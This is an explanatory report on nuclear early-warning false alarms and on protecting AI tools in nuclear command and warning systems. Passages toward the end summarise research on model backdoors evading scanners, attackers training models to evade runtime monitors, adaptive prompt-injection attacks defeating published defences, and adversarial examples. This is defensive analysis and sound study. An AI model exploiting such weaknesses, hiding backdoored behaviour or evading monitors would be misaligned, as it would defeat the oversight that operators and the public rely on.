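On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which then ran American bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the warning to test data that accidentally entered the live system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. It says that software simulating an attack was running as a test and somehow reached the live display, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

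Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Radar sites reported no attack to the warning center, and satellite data did not confirm one. The Union of Concerned Scientists says these checks took six minutes, while the National Security Archive says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that there was no attack. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software.

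The second false warning came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, then 200. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo that bomber crews received orders to start their engines in less than two minutes (U.S. Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980).

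In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts disbelieved the numbers within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. At one point, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had all supposedly landed already. It still took 32 minutes to formally end the emergency conference. Three days later the fault returned, and bomber crews started their engines again because a software change meant to catch it did not work at first.

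One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, then another about 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June 1980 better, because the faulty chip behind that alarm produced numbers made of twos and zeros.

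On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, probably because of sunlight reflected from high clouds. Horowitz and colleagues recount that a siren sounded, a red screen flashed, and the system gave its report the "highest" confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he reported a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. By his account, he decided within about five minutes and knew he had been right when nothing had happened after 23 minutes. The story relies heavily on his own interviews.

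The false alarm over a Norwegian research rocket on 25 January 1995 was a different kind of error, because the Russian radar was working properly. It detected a real rocket whose early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway's advance notice had not reached the radar crew. The warning went as far as President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. Officers kept tracking the rocket and, reportedly after about eight minutes, saw that it was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russian leaders ever considered it a likely attack.

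None of the four was a deliberate deception, so they are limited evidence that people would catch one. The chip produced nonsense because it failed at random. A competent intruder would show every command post the same plausible attack, and would try to alter the sensor readings that exposed the chip's error. The 1979 alarm is closer to a deception, since engineers had designed the simulation to look like a real attack. Staff caught it only by checking sensors that the simulation had not reached.

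### How likely is an attack after one alarm?

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why:

P(attack | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm, *d* is the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* is the chance that it raises a false alarm on a day without an attack. Suppose *p* is one in a million, *d* is 99% and *f* is one in 10,000. In 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 10,099 alarms would be real, so each alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real.

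A second sensor with the same accuracy could be added, with both required to raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both would detect 98 of the 100 attacks, and both would raise a false alarm on only one day in 100 million. Of 99 double alarms, 98 would be real, or about 99%. This is the mathematical case for independent confirmation, although it misses one more attack in every hundred than a single sensor would.

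A double alarm is less reliable if an adversary can fake alarms on both sensors at once. Suppose the chance of this on any given day is one in 100,000. Over 100 million days there would be about 1,000 faked double alarms and 98 real ones, so the chance that a double alarm is real would fall to about 9%. It would fall even though the sensors are as accurate as before, because their errors are no longer independent. A shared computer that puts the same false data on both displays would have the same effect.

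| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false or faked alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, ordinary day | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors, ordinary day | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| Two sensors that an adversary can fake, ordinary day | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| One sensor, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
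| Two sensors, crisis, with an adversary who waits for one | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

All these rates are invented. Real sensors pick up possible threats much more often than once in 10,000 days. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held to evaluate possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980, or about one every four days. They counted another 3,703 routine conferences for harmless events, such as other heat sources or changes to the sensors. Only four warnings went on to the next stage, which brought in senior officers, and none reached the final stage, which would have included the president. Crews therefore had constant practice at dismissing alarms.

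That practice can make people complacent. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of a "complacency about handling [false alarms] that disturbs me". Brown assured Carter that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from causing people to ignore a real one. An adversary planning an attack could try to exploit such complacency by causing false alarms for weeks beforehand. The crews had handled the false data well, but there was some confusion while they looked for its source, and Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

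### Why a deceiver would choose a crisis

The same alarm from the same sensor is much more convincing in a crisis, because officers have more reason to expect an attack and so need less evidence to believe in one. If the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, a single alarm raises it to about 91%, even though the alarm is no harder to fake.

An adversary who wanted to cause a false warning would therefore probably wait for a crisis. This should make officers more suspicious of alarms in a crisis, but they may not know by how much. In the table's last row, a faked double alarm is as likely that day as a real attack, so the chance that the alarm is real is about 50%. An officer who applied Bayes' rule correctly but still used the ordinary rate of faking, one in 100,000, would put it at 99%.

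History gives some support to the idea that people are more likely to doubt a false warning when tensions are low. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that tensions were low at the time of the 1979 alarm, so there was some scepticism from the start. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials might have been jumpier if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political dispute. Petrov's case is a counterexample. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with Washington were terrible, but he rejected the warning. However, he put the chance that it was real at 50%, and another officer with the same estimate might have reported an attack.

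### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews in the Iraq War shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues point out that people had the final say both times but trusted an incorrect signal from the automated system. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's computer.

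Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use such advice in a military task. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with part of each picture hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

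Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. After AI advice, the rate was 19% among those least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% among people with some familiarity, and fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they become more familiar with it. People who had got every practice aircraft right changed their answer 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who had got none right did so more than 25% of the time.

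These figures measure how often participants relied on the advice, not how often they made mistakes, because switching was the right choice when the advice was correct. They also give little support to the idea that people defer to AI in particular, because participants switched more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm when the source was said to be well tested.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for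 cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as well tested as when it was not, but the description made almost no difference to civilians.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the results, but the experiment cannot show this. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI much more familiar.

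The study's result for algorithm aversion is harder to accept. Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but the advice was correct in only about half of all trials, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer and there was nothing to change.

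Even the cadets' 8.3% would be a high error rate for nuclear warning, but the figure shouldn't be applied directly to warning crews. They are specialists who train constantly, work in teams and have other sensors to consult. They would also be under far more stress than students earning bonus points on a course. Neither experiment tested what happens when the machine fails to raise an alarm, which is how an attacker would hide a real attack. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator studies in which people using a good but imperfect automated aid tended to miss problems it did not flag.

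A language model might be harder to resist than the algorithm in these experiments, which gave only a one-word verdict. It could write a fluent argument for a wrong conclusion and answer an officer's objections. It could also list the evidence against its own conclusion, which might help the officer find the mistake. Experiments on aircraft silhouettes cannot show which effect would be stronger.

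### When the human sees only what the AI passes on

The case for relying on human review is mostly historical. Machines raised false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and people kept them from leading to an attack. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980 because people had correctly judged the electronic errors. Brown told Carter that there were enough safeguards to keep the United States from taking offensive action on false information. American policy still relies on people to catch false warnings when it promises to keep a person in the loop.

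But the crews in 1980 relied on other data as well as common sense. According to Brown's memo, the screens with the false totals also showed the satellite and radar readings, which were blank. Duty officers therefore suspected a false alarm from the start. NORAD's screen never showed the false numbers because its data came by another route. If the screens had shown only "200 missiles, high confidence", the same officers would have had much less evidence for judging the warning.

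AI could produce a screen like that. Shanahan warns that AI outside formal nuclear command could influence leaders without their knowledge, and that a real crisis may leave no time to ask about it. A sensor-fusion model that reports a single score would raise the same problem inside the warning system, unless officers could still see the separate readings.

The single alarm on an ordinary day is real about 1% of the time. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the AI's output approves 95% of real alarms and 95% of false ones, because they look the same on the screen. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack after this approval is still 1%, so the approval adds no information. Suppose a second reviewer, who can see raw radar data, approves 95% of real alarms but only 10% of false ones. That reviewer's approval raises the chance to about 9%, and a rejection lowers it to well below 1%. A president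 who hears that "an officer has confirmed the warning" may not know which kind of reviewer it was.

Human review can also fail because people follow a rule without exercising judgment. In June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. The precaution was reasonable because the crews had only minutes to escape a real attack and could easily shut their engines down again. But it meant that anyone who could change the number on the officer's screen could put American bombers on alert. After the incident, officers had instructions that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. The command centers also kept a secure telephone line open so that people could overrule a false computer display.

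Such precautions can become dangerous if an adversary notices them. In 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces go on alert and do the same. One official replied only that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. Someone who faked a warning might not need to convince a president if the warning led one side to make visible preparations and the other to react to them.

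Having a human in the loop is therefore not always enough. Human review has worked well when people had separate information, time to compare it and permission to doubt the machine, but a crew without these would still count as a human in the loop.

### Could AI expose a false alarm?

AI might also help people recognise false warnings, and Agahi describes three ways. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier missiles. It could look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a fault. It could also use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is really a missile. The defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for this last purpose for the US Space Force in 2024. Horowitz and colleagues add that faster processing could give leaders more time to decide, provided that they do not simply act sooner.

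In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. They report that the Pentagon has since given nuclear uses "a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on protecting NC3 from cyberattack has continued, so there is little public evidence of how well AI exposes false warnings in practice.

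The four historical cases give some idea of where AI would help. NORAD fixed the faulty chip problem without AI, using ordinary error checks that compared the outgoing message with the original data and an alarm that told its own staff whenever an attack message went out. Software could have matched the Norwegian rocket's radar track to Norway's notice of the launch, if somebody had entered the notice into the system.

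A classifier would have helped with the Soviet alarm only if its training data had included similar sunlit clouds. A modern classifier might have failed completely on the 1979 alarm. Developers have to train on simulated attacks, and the false data came from a simulated attack, so a model could have classified it as a perfect example of a real attack.

A simple comparison with the radars would have exposed the 1979 data as false. AI would probably be most useful for finding such disagreements between sensors quickly and showing them to the crew. If an assistant reported that the satellites show 1,400 missiles and the radars show none, an officer would have something to investigate, but combining the two into a 60% chance of attack would hide the disagreement, which is the most important fact.

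Software that removes false alarms also gives an attacker a new target. If it deletes tracks that do not look like missiles, an adversary who can deceive it could hide a real attack, and the crew would have no reason to look for the missing tracks. The risk is smaller if the software marks a track as doubtful and leaves it on the screen, but then the crew still has to deal with the false alarms that the software was supposed to remove.

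## What makes an AI model harder to deceive or corrupt?

Several defences make a learned model harder to fool, but none holds up reliably against an attacker who knows how the defence works and can practise against it. The most dependable measures protect the data on its way to the model, or limit the damage from a wrong output, rather than changing the model itself. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests on photographs and commercial language models, because nobody has published a test of a defended missile-warning model.

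### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it is still learning. Developers write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's parameters and *L* the loss. For each image, the training program searches for the change *δ*, no larger than *ε*, that raises the loss most. It then adjusts *θ* to lower the loss on the altered image, and repeats this many times over the whole training set. The search is approximate, so the model learns to resist the attacks that the search happens to find.

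*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained in this way with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three standard collections of photographs, tested with a combination of four strong attacks.

| Collection | Largest change to each pixel | Best undefended model, ordinary images | Most robust model, ordinary images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
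| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 3.1% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.1% | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1.6% | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The gain is large, since attacks of this strength usually reduce an undefended model's accuracy to almost nothing. But the most robust ImageNet model gets 21% of ordinary photographs wrong, compared with 9% for the best undefended one. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design. Comparing models of the same design, Bunzel found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. The owner of a warning system would have to accept a higher daily risk of missed launches or false alarms in exchange for protection against an attack that might never happen.

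The protection is also narrow. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CIFAR-10 against attacks that change pixel values by a small total amount. The model classified 69.7% of images correctly under that attack, but only 2.08% under an attack that slightly distorts the shapes in the picture.

Retraining the model on the distortions raised its accuracy against them from 2.08% to 54.5%, but its accuracy against the original attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. Retraining it again on a third kind of attack cut its accuracy against the distortions to 11.2%. A warning centre that hurriedly retrained its classifier to counter a new attack could reopen an old weakness in the same way. Dai and colleagues reduced the problem by also penalising the model for large swings in its outputs. With this penalty,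 the first model scored 48.2% against the distortions without having trained on them, though training took twice as long.

Adversarial training can also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks designed on adversarially trained models work better against other models than attacks designed on ordinary ones. A government that published a robust model might therefore give its rivals a better substitute to develop attacks on.

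### A guarantee against small changes

Certified defences replace the race between attack and defence with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version of one method. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. No change to the image smaller than a radius *R* can alter that answer:

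*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

*σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and *p*B is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because, when the change to an image is small, most of the noisy copies that could arise from the altered image could also have arisen from the original. In the worst case, a change of size 0.3 cuts the winning share from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 cuts it to 50%. The system can only estimate the shares by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and every image requires many runs of the model.

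The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels. With brightness running from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.64 to one pixel or of 0.0064 to each of 10,000 pixels. The attack on the 10,000-pixel classifier described earlier changed each pixel by 0.02, which gives a size of 2, so this guarantee would not cover it. With the same noise, a radius of 2 would require 99.997% of the noisy copies to agree.

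A missile seen from orbit fills only a few pixels, so a radius of 0.64 covers a large change to each one. If the target fills ten pixels, each can change by 0.2, a fifth of the full brightness range. But with so few pixels, noise with *σ* = 0.5 might hide a dim target completely.

Other methods limit how fast the model's score can change. If the score changes by at most *K* for each unit of change in the image, a score of size *s* cannot cross zero until the image has changed by *s*/*K*. In the 10,000-pixel classifier, if every weight has a size of 0.01, *K* is √(10,000 × 0.01²), or 1. The image scored −1, so no change smaller than 1 could have turned it into a "missile". These guarantees are certain and require running the model only once, but they are hard to obtain for a large network.

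*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks of this kind with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they could certify a correct answer at a radius of 1 for 22.4% of images, up from 14.2% for an earlier design, and their accuracy on ordinary images was 41.0%. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed model had certified 37% of images at the same radius, with 57% accuracy on ordinary images. These results are far below what a warning system would need.

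### Why a decoy can get a certificate

A certificate covers every small numerical change to the image the system received, but it doesn't establish whether that image was misleading. If a radar model classifies a balloon as a warhead in 90% of noisy copies of its image, the formula guarantees that the model will keep classifying it as a warhead after any small change. A classification of the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 could have received an excellent certificate, because the radar had measured a real rocket accurately.

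In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certification does not yet amount to security. An image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. The usual certificates also do not cover rotations and shifts, which alter many pixels without changing what a person would see. The team, which includes a researcher from Australia's defence science agency, adds that certificates can help attackers by revealing where a search for adversarial examples would be futile. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal the method now gives, so a warning centre might use smoothing to flag uncertified classifications for a closer look.

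Extending these guarantees to language tools is even harder. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the image a model reads but not the accompanying text.

### When unusual means real

A detector of unusual inputs compares each new recording with the training data and flags any that differ too much. Developers set the threshold. If it flags 1% of harmless events and the system examines 1,000 heat sources a day, the crew gets about ten flags a day.

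Software that flags unusual recordings may also flag a real nuclear attack, because its training data contain no recordings of one. It should therefore pass flagged recordings to the crew instead of discarding them.

Detectors can also be fooled. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published detectors with attacks that deceived both the classifier and the detector. Physical checks are harder for an outsider to beat. The LiDAR check that exposed phantom cars measured how much light came back, which an attacker cannot change by recalculating a pattern. But an intruder who edits the data can enter any brightness, so physical checks need unaltered readings.

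### Signatures on data

A digital signature protects a sensor reading much as an authentication tag protects an order. The sensor signs each reading with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot forge one.

Digitally signing data at the sensor protects against the most successful attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker edits the file between the sensor and the model. An intruder in the processing centre would then have to steal the signing key, interfere before the signing, or take over the computer that checks the signatures. Older satellites and radars may lack the equipment to sign their data. Signatures also take time to send over slow links. A common type is 512 bits long, which takes about seven seconds at 75 bits per second.

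The same method protects training records and finished models. IC3's *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from American agencies and foreign partners in May 2025, recommends it along with encryption, secure storage and data provenance records, which show where each item came from and who changed it. The NSA lists signatures as a way to authenticate trusted revisions of data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses the advice to defence companies and owners of National Security Systems, among others. By law, National Security Systems include those for commanding military forces, so the advice is relevant to NC3, but it is general good practice rather than a nuclear standard.

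A valid signature shows only that the data have not changed since someone signed them. A satellite's pictures of a staged exercise would carry a valid signature, and a supplier could sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor. Provenance records are most useful after someone discovers that a source is false, because the owner can then find all the data that came from it, remove them and retrain the model.

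### Screening a model before use

The scanners described earlier can find many simple backdoors but have done worse on harder cases. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, Microsoft's scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Khilar's method did not find the trigger in any of 16 models whose maker had prepared for the search, although the backdoor still worked every time in at least eight of them.

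Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to detect when it is about to misbehave. Given a normal case and one in which the backdoor was active, they correctly picked the active one more than 99% of the time, even without examples of the trigger. This would suit an owner who cannot guess which phrase or military situation an attacker has chosen as the trigger. However, the experiments used backdoors that researchers had built themselves, and a real attacker might train a model to evade the monitor.

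The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on an American government research programme, stresses the value of redundant defences. The programme began by trying to detect backdoors and later put more effort into making them harmless, whether or not they had been found. That emphasis seems right for military buyers, who will rarely be able to inspect a supplier's original training data.

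### Keeping instructions apart from text

Developers try to stop prompt injection by helping the model distinguish its user's request from the material it reads. One technique, Spotlighting, marks which text the model should trust. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model returns to its task.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Against a fixed list of known attacks, the attack success rate was as low as 1%. When a search program revised its attacks in response to the defence, the rate rose above 95% for both. People in a competition with more than 500 participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

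Restricting what a model can do after it reads untrusted text makes it safer. A summariser of foreign news could run without email, file access or commands, and return only a date, a place, a source and a claim chosen from a fixed list. An instruction hidden in an article could still make it enter a false claim, but could not make it delete a message or send data elsewhere. Always recording the source also gives the next reader a better chance of noticing that two reports come from the same website. However, the tool would be less flexible and would lose any important detail that did not fit these fields.

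### Defences that work until someone studies them

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The developers had tested against existing attacks, often ones written for other models. A defence can do well on such a test by recognising those attacks, just as an adversarially trained classifier learns the kind of change used in its training. A real attacker chooses a method after the defence is in place, and needs only one that works.

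These success rates would not carry over directly to a nuclear system. The researchers had ample computing power and feedback on each attempt, which an outsider attacking a classified tool would not get. Secrecy therefore gives real protection, but that protection ends if someone steals a copy of the model, and the owner may not learn of the theft. Testers who play the part of attackers, often called red teams, should therefore have full access to the model and its defences. If they fail even with this access, an outsider is less likely to succeed.

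Even if 300 independent attacks on a model all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and that figure covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in September 2026 that nuclear safety reviews have assumed engineers can adequately test a technology, and that this assumption may no longer hold for AI.

### Why a 97% score can mislead

An average score counts every test case equally, but an attacker looks for the few cases the model gets wrong and uses those. A classifier that passes 9,990 of 10,000 tests is 99.9% accurate, but an enemy who learns what the ten failures have in common may be able to fool it whenever they choose.

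Even without an attacker, models with high average scores can answer inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 leading models on 544 simple questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on all four tries at each of the four variants, 16 answers in total.

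If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because a model often gets the same question wrong repeatedly while answering its variants correctly. This is better for an ordinary user but worse for a defender, because an attacker can plan an attack around an error that repeats reliably.

Models from different companies also share some weaknesses. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A warning centre that bought two models from different suppliers could not assume that one would catch the other's mistakes.

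Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason did little to reduce these errors. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the consistent score from 55% to 98% in mathematics and procedures, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. Individual human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right.

Kelly and colleagues tested general models, not warning systems, and chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. Their percentages therefore cannot predict how often a missile classifier would fail. But their method would work well for testing one. Developers could replay each simulated launch with small changes in timing, cloud and viewing angle, and report how often the classifier got every version right.

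### Leaving AI out, or letting it only advise

The simplest defence is to keep learned models out of functions where a wrong output would be dangerous, which leaves attackers no model to poison there. If the owner still wants AI in missile warning, the model can be limited to giving advice, while a separate system of fixed rules alone decides whether to raise a formal alert.

| Arrangement | What an attacker gains by deceiving the AI | What the owner gives up |
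|---|---|---|
| No learned model | Nothing, though the fixed rules may have weaknesses of their own | All of the AI's help with faint or complicated signals |
| The AI only advises | A chance to mislead the crew, but no power to raise or cancel an alert | Automatic alerts for launches that only the AI detects, and automatic removal of false alarms |
| The AI can add alerts | A way to cause a false alert | Some protection against false alarms |
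| The AI can cancel alerts | A way to hide a real attack | Some protection against missed attacks |

Suppose fixed rules detect 95 of 100 simulated launches and a learned model detects those and four more. If the model is only advisory, the system raises 95 formal alerts, and the crew gets a note from the model about the other four. They would have to notice the note, believe it and check the sensors, which takes time they may not have. If the rules do not cover a new type of missile, many more launches could go without a formal alert. The crew is also still exposed to automation bias, so they need to see the fixed system's readings separately from the model's output.

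Excluding neural networks from the formal alert seems justified despite the drawbacks, because engineers can inspect fixed rules far more thoroughly than a trained network. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make a similar point about arms control in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, and they argue that methods for reading a neural network's internal workings cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. The case for exclusion is weaker in maintenance planning or the search for software flaws, where engineers can check the model's suggestions before acting on them.

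Keeping AI out of the formal alert would not stop the influence from outside systems that Shanahan describes. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all its forces relies on AI to interpret the data and also aims to integrate NC3. Officials would also have to label AI-produced information from that wider network so that a warning crew does not count it as independent confirmation.

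## What keeps warnings and orders getting through under attack?

Nuclear states protect their orders mainly by sending them over several routes that fail for different reasons. Jamming a satellite may leave the submarine radio working, and an attack that destroys a command centre may miss the aircraft that can replace it. Specialists use the term assured communication for the aim of getting authentic warnings and orders through despite jamming, intrusion or destruction. Anything that all the routes share weakens this protection, as AI tools installed across the whole network would.

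### Routes with different weaknesses

Nuclear explosions black out some radio frequencies for much longer than others. Guerrero reports that American above-ground tests did not affect very low and low frequency signals that followed the ground, but blacked out higher frequencies for minutes to days. The extremely high frequencies that protected satellites use should recover within minutes. An explosion can also produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics and cables.

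| Route | What it can survive | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protected satellites | Strong jamming, and nuclear explosions after a short blackout | Attacks on the satellites or their ground stations |
| Very low frequency radio | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere | Strikes on the shore transmitters; it is also slow and one-way |
| High frequency radio | The loss of every satellite, because signals bounce off the upper atmosphere | Blackouts of minutes to days after nuclear explosions |
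| Ultra high frequency radio between points in sight of each other | The loss of satellites and cables | Short range, and blackouts during an attack |
| Land lines | Radio jamming | Strikes on fixed sites, and electromagnetic pulse |
| Command aircraft | The loss of command centres on the ground | Lack of runways, refuelling or safe airspace |

Two kinds of aircraft back up the American ground centres. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can carry the president and the defence secretary. The E-6B passes orders to submarines through a long trailing wire, and Hays writes that its crew can launch land-based missiles if the launch centres no longer work. Cortino and Murphy write that one of the four E-4Bs is always in the air, but the Air Force promises only that one is always on alert, and an aircraft on alert would still have to take off before a missile reached its runway.

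According to an American admiral whom Guerrero cites, the Navy kept in contact with its Trident submarines more than 99.99% of the time over the long term. That is strong evidence that the radio works in peacetime, but not that it would work if the transmitters were attacked.

The routes are also less independent than they look in the table. One explosion can black out several radio bands, and Hays notes that many important sites are clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs. Warnings have fewer backups than orders. The United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which Hays says left it more exposed to missiles from the south. In 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from that direction. Satellites should still detect the launch, but radar confirmation might come late or not at all.

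### How one flaw can defeat five backups

Suppose an order can travel over five routes, each with a 20% chance of failing during an attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose all five use the same software, and there is a 0.01 probability that a flaw in it stops every route. The probability of total failure becomes

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*) · *qⁿ* = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.0103

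where *s* is the probability of the shared failure, *q* is the probability that one route fails by itself, and *n* is the number of routes. The result is about 1%, some 32 times worse than before. Five more routes with the same software would hardly help, because the flaw would stop all ten.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. It destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The rocket had two navigation computers in case one broke, but both ran the same software. The backup failed first, and the main computer failed for the same reason a fraction of a second later.

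AI could still be worth using if it made each route more reliable. The table compares a mild attack with a severe one. In the mild attack, each route fails with probability 0.2 with or without the software. In the severe attack, the software cuts that probability from 0.5 to 0.2. In both cases, the software has a 0.01 probability of failing and stopping every route that uses it.

| Routes using the shared software | Chance that all five fail, mild attack | Chance that all five fail, severe attack |
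|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 3.1% |
| Three | 0.07% | 0.45% |
| Four | 0.23% | 0.58% |
| Five | 1.03% | 1.03% |

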